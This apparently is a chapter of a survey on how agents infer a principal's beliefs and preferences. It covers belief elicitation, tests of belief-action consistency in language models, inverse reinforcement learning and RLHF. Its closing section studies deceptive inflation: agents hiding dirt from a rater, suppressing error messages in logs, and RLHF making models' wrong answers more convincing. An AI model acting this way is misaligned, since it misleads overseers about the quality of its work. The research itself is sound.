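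Lu's method suits an agent that works for a loan officer or a doctor and can study hundreds of similar decisions. Drèze's method is worth trying when the principal already has to choose between actions that change the odds, because the agent can then learn from choices she would make anyway. If she would no longer care about money in one of the states, payment gives her no reason to think carefully about her answers on that state, even with a proxy. The agent then has to rely on unpaid answers.

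Small errors in the wife's answers about the drug matter only if they move her implied belief from one side of the prognosis to the other. If the prognosis is 50%, the agent should refuse the policy for every estimate in the table of her answers. If it is 12%, the agent should refuse the policy if her second answer is 40% and buy it if that answer is 35%.

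## Testing stated beliefs against choices

An agent that has asked its principal for a probability can check whether she acts on it, but one decision is weak evidence. If the walker puts the chance of rain at 10% and takes her umbrella, she may not believe the 10%, or she may hate getting wet. Over many decisions, however, some patterns of choice are impossible for anyone who believes what she reports, whatever she wants. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified these patterns and looked for them in language models.

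### Two conditions that need no utility function

Imagine a doctor who sees many patients. For each one she reports a probability $p$ that the patient has a certain disease and chooses an action $a$. We later learn the truth $\theta$, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The first condition is that once we know her report, her action tells us nothing more about the truth:

$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

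Suppose she reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 200 patients and treats half of them. Of the 100 she treated, 45 had the disease, but only 15 of the 100 she didn't treat had it. Her reports were right on average, since 60 of the 200 were ill. But she must have had other information about who had the disease, which she used in her decisions and left out of her reports.

Someone who is honestly mistaken can still meet the condition. If only 20 of the 200 patients had the disease, she was far too pessimistic, but she still passes if she treated ten of them. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for people whose attitudes to risk are unusual because they feel losses more keenly than gains or distort probabilities when they weigh their options.

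The second condition is that her choices move in a consistent direction as her reports rise. If she can only treat or not treat, she should treat at least as often when she reports 60% as when she reports 40%. With a third option, such as ordering more tests, no single rule of this kind covers every action, because she might order tests mostly in the middle of the range. So we give each action a score. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$ be how much better action $a$ is for her when the disease is present than when it is absent, and let $\pi_a(p)$ be the share of cases with report $p$ in which she takes that action. For some set of scores that are not all equal, the average score must never fall as the report rises:

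$$\sum_a \pi_a(p)\, d_a \le \sum_a \pi_a(p')\, d_a \quad \text{whenever } p < p'$$

We don't have to know her scores, only whether any scores work. In this example, 0 for no treatment, ½ for tests and 1 for treatment will do:

| Report | No treatment | Tests | Treatment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 |
| 95% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 |

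### Why the two conditions are enough

Someone who always chose the best action given her belief would meet both conditions, but neither people nor language models are that reliable. Yamin and colleagues therefore allow for a near-rational chooser, who sets the probability $\lambda_a$ of taking each action so as to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a\, EU_p(a) - C(\lambda)$$

Here $EU_p(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given the belief $p$, and $C$ is a convex function that penalises some mixes of actions more than others. Depending on the shape of $C$, she may make occasional mistakes, which become rarer the more expected utility they lose, or she may stick close to a habit.

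Her utility may depend on the action and the truth, but not on the evidence, such as the patient's age. Without that restriction, we could explain any behaviour by supposing she likes whatever she does in each case. For much the same reason, Wilder, one of the paper's authors, concludes in the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can't usefully attribute beliefs without some standard of rationality.

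A near-rational chooser meets both conditions. The evidence affects her choice only through $p$, so she is equally likely to treat two patients with the same $p$, even if only one is ill. A higher $p$ also makes actions with high scores more attractive relative to the others, so she shifts towards them.

Conversely, if a doctor's record meets both conditions, we can construct a near-rational chooser who believes every report and would leave the same record. We show this for two actions, assuming that the share of patients the doctor treats, $\pi(p)$, rises with $p$. We give the chooser a utility function under which treating beats not treating by $p - t$, where $t$ is any threshold between 0 and 1. The chooser picks the probability of treating, $\lambda$, that maximises $\lambda(p-t) - c(\lambda)$. At the maximum, the slope of the penalty, $c'(\lambda)$, equals $p - t$, so we choose a penalty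 whose slope at $\lambda = \pi(p)$ is $p - t$. Since $\pi(p)$ rises with $p$, this slope rises with $\lambda$, and the penalty is convex as required.

The chooser now treats as often as the doctor does at every report. The first condition ensures that the outcomes match too. The chooser sees only $p$, so among patients with the same report, her actions are unrelated to who is ill, and so are the doctor's.

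### Results for language models

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. These models date from 2025, and newer ones exist. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used real patient data, and the other two used statistical models built by a paediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The researchers asked for the probability of the condition and the diagnosis in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. For the diagnosis, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

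All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much the failures mattered, the researchers tried to predict the truth from the report alone and then from the report and the action together.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks where choices clearly rose with reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
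| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. It averaged 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

For the second test, the researchers sorted the reports into five groups and searched for the scores that gave the largest steady rise from each group to the next. Nine combinations showed a clear rise throughout. Six were compatible with choices that stayed flat in places, and one, Llama on fever, clearly violated the condition. Llama's choices about crying infants had the largest rise but also reflected the most information missing from its reports. So a model's decisions can consistently follow its reports even when the reports omit a lot of information.

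Noise may explain some of the failures on the first test, because the models' answers typically varied by about ten percentage points when the same question was repeated. If a report is a noisy measurement of a belief, the action is a second measurement and will add information even if there is no concealment.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allowed for this noise. They tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case and inferred one underlying belief from all the answers. For the most capable models, the decisions added little information about the truth beyond that inferred belief, below 5% on the paper's relative measure. This test is easier to pass, because the inferred belief already draws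 on the decisions. But in the best models, one stated probability retained over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

However, a model that reports a probability in one conversation and makes a decision in another may have reached a different belief in each. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the models' probabilities depended on the reasoning that preceded them.

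### What a pass or a failure leaves open

Passing the tests shows only that someone who believed the reports could have made the same choices. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver. A doctor who reported accurate probabilities copied from a reference book but acted on hunches would also pass the first test if her hunches were based on the same evidence as the probabilities, because nothing in that evidence can improve on an accurate probability.

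The tests can't establish the scale of the reports either, because they don't determine the principal's utilities. Suppose a doctor treats whenever she thinks the chance of disease is above 20%, but her stake in the outcome leads her to report nine times the odds she believes, as can happen under a scoring rule. She reports beliefs of 10%, 20% and 50% as 50%, 69% and 90%. The order is the same, so she passes both tests, but she appears to treat only above 69%. An agent that used this threshold would withhold treatment when a reliable diagnostic test put the chance at 40%, although she would want to treat.

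Outcomes would not show whether she reported her real beliefs. If only 20% of the patients she put at 69% had the disease, she could have misreported accurate beliefs, or she could have honestly believed 69% and been too pessimistic. Even a doctor who reported the chance of health instead of disease would pass the test, because under some utility function treatment is better for healthy patients.

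We can check the scale if we can also set the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder told models to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 20%. In other versions, they described a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, or offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. All three versions imply a threshold of 20% for someone who maximises the average payoff. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This check relies on the model adopting the payoffs it is given, just as the hypothetical question about money relied on the wife adopting a probability.

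A failure also doesn't prove that a report was insincere. A principal who rounds her beliefs to the nearest 10% will fail the first test if we have enough data, so the size of the failure matters more than its statistical significance. A principal may also fail because her utility depends on the evidence. Suppose the walker hates getting wet on cold mornings and underestimates how often it rains on them. Among the mornings when she reports a 30% chance of rain, it rains more often on the cold ones, and those are the ones when she takes her umbrella. Her choices then help predict rain even though her reports are honest.

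### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Economists have compared people's stated beliefs with their choices mostly in games, where each player's payoff depends on what the other player does. The researcher asks a player what she expects the other to do, works out which choice would earn her the most money if she were right, and checks whether she makes that choice. Unlike the tests above, this method assumes she wants only the money.

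Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game with two options for 60 rounds and paid them for accurately predicting their opponent's moves. The students' choices fitted their stated beliefs 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Their predictions were slightly less accurate than a simple average of the opponent's past moves, but that average fitted their choices only about 55% of the time. People can therefore act on beliefs that are less accurate than ones they could easily have formed.

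People's choices are less consistent with their stated beliefs in harder games. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) found that people failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of 14 games with three options for each player. The stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than the choices did, and a statistical test rejected consistency even after allowing for random errors. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found that 67% of choices were best replies to stated beliefs in ten other games with three options.

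Wrong assumptions about what people want explain little of the gap between their stated beliefs and their choices. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021) asked players to rank every pair of payoffs, for themselves and the other player, before they chose. Using these rankings instead of money raised the share of choices consistent with stated beliefs only from 54% to 57%, although both the rankings and the beliefs were on the screen when people chose. Inconsistent choices were less common when they would have cost more, which is how a near-rational chooser might behave.

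Another explanation is that people don't have one settled probability to report. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, suggest that someone who is unsure about a football match may think an outcome is 60% likely when she accepts a bet and 33% likely on her way home, without learning anything new. In one experiment, they asked people for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, and the answers often changed. People with more uncertain beliefs were also less consistent. An agent can reduce this problem by asking on several occasions and averaging the answers, but averaging won't help if people think about the situation differently when they choose, as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results suggest they do.

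### Applying the tests to a human principal

The walker would be a good subject for both tests. Each morning her agent could ask her how likely she thinks rain is, note whether she takes her umbrella and later record whether it rained. Both tests compare groups of cases with similar reports, so the agent would need to ask only once each morning. Two hundred mornings would give five groups of 40, enough to detect a large inconsistency but probably not a small one.

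The first test also requires that the agent can observe the outcome whatever the principal does, and that her action doesn't change it. Rain meets both requirements. Loan repayment doesn't meet the first requirement, because nobody learns whether the applicants a loan officer refused would have repaid. The second test needs no outcomes, so the agent could still check whether the officer refuses more applicants as he reports higher chances of default.

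But an agent can't put its principal in a fresh conversation. She remembers what she reported and may choose differently to stay consistent with it. Nyarko and Schotter raise the possibility that she may also decide first and then report a belief that justifies her choice. Either would make the tests easier to pass. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking for beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later choices. However, Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that paying for accurate reports changed how some people played in the early rounds, while simple unpaid questions did not. This is another reason for an agent to prefer unpaid questions.

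Neither test works for the paralysed man's wife, who faces a single event. Testing her reports about the weather instead would not help, because she has no comparable stake in it.

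## Inferring beliefs and rewards from behaviour over time

Most of what an agent can observe about its principal is everyday behaviour, such as which train she takes, when she replaces a machine and which jobs she applies for, rather than bets or answers to questions. Each of these choices affects what she can choose later. Economists have inferred preferences from records of such choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000 and call it *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

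*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to estimate what Google Maps users want from a route. Routes alone would not show whether a driver avoids a road because she dislikes it or because she wrongly expects a traffic jam.

### A model of choices over time

Both fields describe the person's problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

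- the situations $s$ she can be in (the literature calls these states, but they are not the states of the earlier sections)
- the actions $a$ she can take
- a reward $r(s,a)$, which is the utility she gets at once from an action
- her transition beliefs $p(s'|s,a)$, which are the probabilities she gives to each next situation
- a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which is how much a reward next period is worth to her compared with the same reward now.

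The value of an action is its immediate reward plus what she expects to follow:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is how well she expects to do from situation $s'$ onwards. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so both fields assume that she chooses better actions more often, according to the *softmax* rule:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

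Economists derive this rule by assuming that she has private reasons that vary from day to day. Computer scientists often assume instead that she values some variety for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. Some early methods in computer science treated the variation as error. It matters which explanation is right, because an agent should correct a principal who sometimes takes the bus by mistake but not one who takes it when a friend is on board.

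### Choices reveal only differences in value

If we divide the softmax probabilities of two actions and take logarithms, everything cancels except

$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73% of mornings and the bus on the rest. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the train is worth 1 more to her than the bus. We don't learn what either is worth on its own, or how much of the difference comes from the trip itself and how much from what she expects to happen afterwards.

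As with bets, different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour over time. Each morning a freelancer either bids for a contract or does routine work, which we know is worth 1 to her. She bids 73% of the time, so a bid must be worth 2 to her. She may think she has a 0.2 chance of winning a contract worth 10 to her, or a 0.4 chance of winning one worth 5. If her agent learns that the real chance for today's contract is 0.15, a bid is worth 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the agent should bid only in the first case.

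Longer problems make the shortage of information worse. With $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, a complete record of behaviour gives $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent log odds. The unknowns are $|S||A|$ rewards, $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ probabilities and a discount factor. With ten situations and three actions, that means 20 known numbers and 301 unknown ones. Even if we knew her beliefs and discount factor, we would still have to find 30 rewards from 20 log odds, one too few for each situation.

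### Reward shaping

That gap of one number per situation has an exact form. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each situation and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

She now gains $h$ when she enters a situation and loses it when she acts there. Over a long run these terms cancel, apart from the one for the situation she starts in, which she can't change, so her choices stay the same. Computer scientists call this *reward shaping* because they first used it to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Kang proves that shaping leaves choices unchanged when beliefs and the discount factor are held fixed. Earlier work in both fields, which Kang cites, proved that no other change to the rewards does this.

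Suppose the commuter gets a reward of 10 for being on time. The train is on time 90% of the time and costs 4, while the bus is on time 60% of the time and costs 2. If we ignore discounting because the trip is short, the train is worth 9 − 4 = 5 and the bus is worth 6 − 2 = 4, which fits her choices. If $h$ is 10 for arriving on time and zero everywhere else, the shaped rewards describe a woman who makes the same choices but doesn't care when she arrives, and instead gets 5 from riding the train and 4 from riding the bus.

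Then the city opens a bus lane, and the bus is on time 90% of the time too.

| What she values | Train | Bus before the lane | Bus after the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being on time, less the cost of the ticket | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| The ride itself | 5 | 4 | 4 |

An agent with the first set of rewards would put her on the bus, but an agent with the second would wrongly keep her on the train, because the old punctuality figures are built into those rewards.

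Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine in which this happened to a simulated four-legged robot. One method learned a reward by imitating expert movement, but that reward depended on how the original body moved. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, the robot failed completely. Another method estimated the shaping term separately and removed it, and the robot learned to crawl using the remaining reward. But Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions, including that rewards don't depend on the action and that chance doesn't affect what happens next. The commuter's situation meets neither condition, since her tickets have different prices and her train is sometimes late.

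*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that we can always fit a principal's behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. This explains nothing, because it amounts to supposing that she likes doing whatever she usually does. The paper also proves that even this reward is good enough for comparing plans, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. An agent that knows more than its principal can't rely on that result, because replacing her beliefs with its own has the same effect on the calculation as changing the transitions.

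Watching her for longer doesn't help either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for a common class of rewards that the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they weight each error by how much it affects the fit to behaviour, so an error that behaviour can't reveal has zero weight.

### Assuming that she knows the true frequencies

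To get further we have to make an assumption, and economists usually start with *rational expectations*, which means that a person's beliefs equal the frequencies with which things actually happen. We can then estimate her beliefs from the record of what followed each action, which leaves only the rewards and perhaps the discount factor unknown. Rawat and Rust point out that some newer methods in computer science also assume rational expectations, without stating it. These methods seem to need no assumption about beliefs because they learn directly from observed moves between situations.

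The assumption can work well. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

An agent that assumes rational expectations can misjudge what a person wants when her beliefs are wrong. Suppose the freelancer thinks her chance of winning is 20% and values a contract at 10, so she values a bid at 2, but she actually wins 30% of her bids. The agent would divide 2 by 0.3 and conclude that a contract is worth only 6.7 to her, mistaking her pessimism for a lack of interest. If it then learned that a particular contract had a 12% chance, it would value the bid at 0.8 and choose routine work, even though the bid is really worth 1.2 to her and is the better choice.

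Rational expectations would be a safer assumption about a commuter who has taken the same train for years than about someone choosing a medical treatment for the first time.

### Fixing the reward for one action

Even under rational expectations, behaviour determines rewards only up to reward shaping. Economists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one *anchor action* in every situation. In Kang's example, the decision is whether to replace a bus engine. Replacing it is the anchor action, and the analyst takes the cost of a new engine as given.

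Kang shows how this settles the rest if we also know the beliefs and the discount factor. Call the anchor action $a_s$ and suppose its reward is zero. Under the softmax rule, the value of any action equals $V(s)$ plus the logarithm of its probability. The value of the anchor is also what she expects to follow it, since its own reward is zero. Putting the two together gives

$$V(s) = \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s') - \log \pi(a_s|s)$$

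This gives one equation and one unknown for each situation, and the system has a single solution. The log odds then give the values of the other actions, and subtracting the value she expects to follow each action leaves its reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization and says it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions even when the model fits past behaviour perfectly. These statements are compatible. Some set of rewards will fit past behaviour whichever anchor we choose, so we can't detect a wrong anchor from that behaviour.

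The commuter shows how easily this happens. Once she reaches the office, her only option is to go to her desk. An analyst might set the reward for that to zero whether she is on time or late, since this seems to be just a convenient starting point. If he also knows that the train costs her 4, he must conclude that riding the bus is as bad for her as paying 5, which is 3 more than the ticket. He has mistaken her dislike of being late for a dislike of buses, so he will be wrong about what she wants when the bus lane opens.

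An anchor based on measurement is safer than one chosen for convenience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that we can fix the average reward across actions in each situation instead of the reward for a single action. In medicine, for example, we could set that average using the recorded outcomes of patients who received standard care. This works if the recorded outcomes measure what the principal cares about.

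### Fixing the whole reward to find the beliefs

Sometimes we know what people want and can infer their beliefs from what they do. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen et al., 2024) does this for professional tennis players, who can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. It assumes that a server wants only to win. A player who often serves in all three directions must then think that each gives her about the same chance of winning, since otherwise she would stick to the best one.

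The researchers used the results of past serves to estimate the real chances of winning with each serve direction, and separately estimated the beliefs that would make the players' choices sensible. The two sets of estimates differed. The players would have won more often if they had always served in the best direction according to the real chances. Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a game on his serve against Novak Djokovic would have risen from 71% to 91.5%. Much of that gain comes from the scoring system, in which raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%. The estimate assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, though the researchers expect that he would in time.

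Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players had wrong beliefs, and that failing to work out the best serve was not their main problem. But the estimated beliefs depend on how far ahead we assume the players think. In ten pairings of top players, a model in which the server thinks only about the current point fitted best in four, and one in which he thinks only about the current serve fitted best in three. A model in which he plans for the whole game fitted best in one, and it usually implied that he was far too pessimistic about his own serve. In the other two pairings, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three.

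The reward may also be less obvious than it looks. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses the same database to study how much risk players take when they serve. A riskier serve is more likely both to win the point outright and to miss. Earlier researchers found that players don't choose the level of risk that wins the most points, and treated this as a small inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes that players know their chances and choose perfectly, but may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with a single shot.

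On that assumption, 119 of 151 players put extra weight on winning rallies, and the weight was statistically significant for 76 of them. The average player lowers his chance of winning each point on his serve by about 0.4 percentage points. Over a tournament the size of the 2025 US Open, this costs him about \$33,000, or 13.5% of his expected prize money. Dupuy argues that neither saving energy nor a special fear of double faults can explain the pattern. Mistaken beliefs might explain it, but the model excludes them by assumption.

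Both studies could be right, because one is about the direction of serves and the other about their risk. But they would lead a coaching agent to do opposite things. If a player serves cautiously because she underestimates her riskier serve, the agent should tell her to use it more. If she serves cautiously because she loves rallies, following that advice would win her more points but leave her less happy.

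### Watching her in two environments

If the commuter's circumstances change, we can learn things from her response that we could not learn from a longer record of her behaviour in the old circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that we can identify a person's rewards up to a constant by watching them in two environments, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

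Let $v$ be the value of being on time and $c$ how much more the train trip costs her than the bus trip. Before the bus lane, the train is 30 percentage points more likely to be on time, and she prefers it by 1. So

$$0.3\,v - c = 1$$

After the lane opens, both options are equally punctual and differ only in cost. If she now takes the bus on 88% of mornings, the log odds imply that she prefers it by 2. Then $c = 2$ and $v = 10$, so we no longer need to guess whether she cares about being on time.

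However, this assumes that she knows how punctual the bus is in both periods. Suppose she never hears about the bus lane and keeps taking the train on 73% of mornings. We would conclude that $-c = 1$, and the equation above would give $v = 0$, meaning that she likes trains and doesn't mind being late. An agent that knew about the lane would leave her on the train, when she only needed to be told about the lane. An agent should therefore check that its principal has noticed a change in circumstances before it draws conclusions from that change.

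The method also assumes that her tastes stay the same, and it needs a large change in the bus's punctuality to work well. If the lane raised it only from 60% to 62%, a small error in the measured odds would produce a large error in $v$.

### Adding stated expectations

We could also ask her what she believes. Charles Manski recommends combining data on people's choices with their reports of what they expect, so that economists don't have to assume what people believe. If the freelancer says her chance of winning is 20%, we divide 2 by 0.2 and conclude that a contract is worth 10 to her. If the commuter says the bus is on time 60% of the time, we know she hasn't heard about the lane.

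Unlike rational expectations, this allows for mistaken beliefs. But it has all the problems of elicitation, and people may not act on the beliefs they state. The number of questions also grows quickly. With ten situations and three actions, a full set of transition beliefs contains 270 separate probabilities. An agent would have to ask about the few that affect its decision and make assumptions about the rest.

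### Estimating mistaken beliefs and goals together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose vegetarian cafe example appears in the first section, tried to infer a person's beliefs and goals at the same time. They listed many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses, worked out which route each combination would lead to, and used Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explained the route the person took. Human volunteers who saw the same routes also explained some of them by false beliefs or temptation.

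In 2017, Chris Baker and colleagues applied a similar idea to a student choosing a food truck for lunch. He walks past a Korean truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Both the model and people who watch this infer that he was hoping for a third truck, a Mexican one. His detour makes sense only if he wanted a truck he couldn't yet see and thought it might be behind the building.

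The student's walk shows his order of preference, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly he held his belief. He would have looked behind the building for a truck he loved even if he thought it unlikely to be there, or for one he liked only slightly better if he strongly expected to find it. Which explanation the model favours depends partly on the prior probabilities its designers gave to different beliefs and preferences. Agreement with human observers doesn't show that those probabilities are right, because the observers could share the same assumptions.

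In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine used estimates of people's beliefs to help them play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. Players usually find the controls confusing. The researchers assumed that each of their twelve participants steered sensibly but misunderstood how the spacecraft worked, and they estimated how each participant thought it worked. Their software could then replace each command with one that had the effect the player intended, and the players did better with this help.

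The researchers could do this because they first learned the players' beliefs from tasks with known goals. They could then use those beliefs to interpret tasks with unknown goals, assuming each player understood the controls the same way in both.

Rawat and Rust find little research on whether people make poor choices because their beliefs are wrong or because they can't work out the best action. They do cite a 2025 study by Mu and colleagues that traces people's mistakes in laboratory experiments to beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule. A no-free-lunch theorem discussed later shows that even if we know someone's beliefs, we can't infer what she wants from her behaviour without knowing how well she plans.

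An agent can still borrow the idea of starting with choices where the goal is clear. If two contracts pay the same and involve the same work, the freelancer will bid for the one she thinks she is more likely to win, however much she values such contracts. Enough of these choices would show which contracts she thinks she is unlikely to win. They would serve the same purpose as Savage's offer of a dollar for a good egg, but the freelancer already makes them as part of her work.

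## Learning from ratings when the rater sees only part of what happened

A principal can also show an agent what she wants by judging its work. Developers train chatbots this way, using a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A rater compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. The usual model of her choice is the softmax rule again, now with two options:

$$\Pr(\tau \text{ chosen over } \tau') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\tau)-G(\tau'))}}$$

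Here $\tau$ is the full record of what happened, $G(\tau)$ is how good that is for the rater, and $\beta$ is how consistently she chooses. The system looks for the $G$ that best fits many such choices, then trains the agent to score highly on it. As with the commuter's train and bus, choices reveal only differences in value. These differences are enough if the rater saw everything, because adding the same constant to every record's value doesn't change which record is best.

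Raters often don't see everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball.

### Two raters and a tidy room

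Suppose an agent cleans a room and a rater looks in from the doorway. She values a clean room at 1 and a room with dirt in plain view at 0. The room looks clean, but there may be dirt under the rug.

Suppose two raters both value a clean room at 1. One is 90% sure that the room is clean and values a room with hidden dirt at 0, so she rates the room 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The other is only 50% sure but values a room with hidden dirt at 0.8, so she rates it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Their ratings are the same, even though the second rater minds hidden dirt much less.

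The agent knows whether it swept the dirt under the rug. Suppose doing so would save it an hour, which it could spend on another job worth 0.3 to either rater.

| | Clean properly | Hide the dirt and do the other job |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater | 1 | 0.3 |
| Value to the second rater | 1 | 1.1 |
| Value if we take the rating at face value | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The agent should clean properly for the first rater and hide the dirt for the second. If it treats the ratings as a direct measure of what each rater wants, it will hide the dirt for both.

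In general, a rater who gives a clean room probability $p$ and rates it 0.9 must value hidden dirt at

$$d = \frac{0.9-p}{1-p}$$

The agent should clean properly if $d$ is below 0.7, which means $p$ is above two thirds. As with the wife's insurance, the agent only needs to know whether the belief is above or below a threshold.

### Training an agent to look good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when a system ignores this problem. In their model, the rater sees only an observation $o$, such as a video or a log file. She gives each possible record a probability $B(\tau|o)$ and judges the work by its expected value:

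$$\sum_\tau B(\tau|o)\,G(\tau)$$

Her choices follow the same formula as before, with this average in place of $G(\tau)$. A system that assumes she saw everything will wrongly treat the average as the value of what really happened, and so will train the agent to do whatever looks best to her.

Lang and colleagues compare the resulting behaviour with the behaviour that would really be best for the rater. They define two ways for it to go wrong:

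- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's work looks better to the rater, and she overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the agent's work is really worse, but she underestimates it by less on average.

They prove that if the trained agent's behaviour is not the best, and the best behaviour does not look best, at least one of the two must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The gap between how good behaviour looks and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained agent's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so its gap is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both.

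Hiding dirt from the first rater is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Another experiment used simulated raters who judged an agent's attempts to install software by its logs. In one task, the agent could suppress error messages. In the other, it could produce a long log that proved the installation had worked but that the rater would rather not read. The experiment compared ordinary training with training that took the rater's beliefs into account.

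| What the rater made of a log that didn't mention the software | Ordinary training | Training that used her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely that the agent had hidden an error | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| 90% likely that the agent had hidden an error | Installs openly | Skips the installation (best) |
| 90% likely that the installation had worked | Skips the installation | Installs with a short log (best) |
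| 10% likely that the installation had worked | Installs with a long log | Installs with a short log (best) |

Real raters can be misled too, even when they could in principle check everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback did not make the models better at these tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

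### What remains unclear when we know the rater's beliefs

The first row of the table shows that knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so we can infer from her choices only an average of the values she places on the two outcomes. Her choices would be equally consistent with her loving to have errors suppressed. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

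The same thing can happen with the tidy room. Suppose we know that the rater is 90% sure the room is clean, but she has never inspected a room, so we don't know that a clean one is worth 1 to her. Her rating of 0.9 fits values of 1 for a clean room and 0 for one with hidden dirt. It also fits values of 0.95 and 0.45, or 0.9 and 0.9.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two accounts of what the rater wants both fit all her choices if and only if, apart from an additive constant, the difference between them averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she sees. Each account must also score a record by adding up rewards for the separate situations in it. In the second installation task, this requirement rules out every alternative account, so the rater's choices are enough to work out what she wants.

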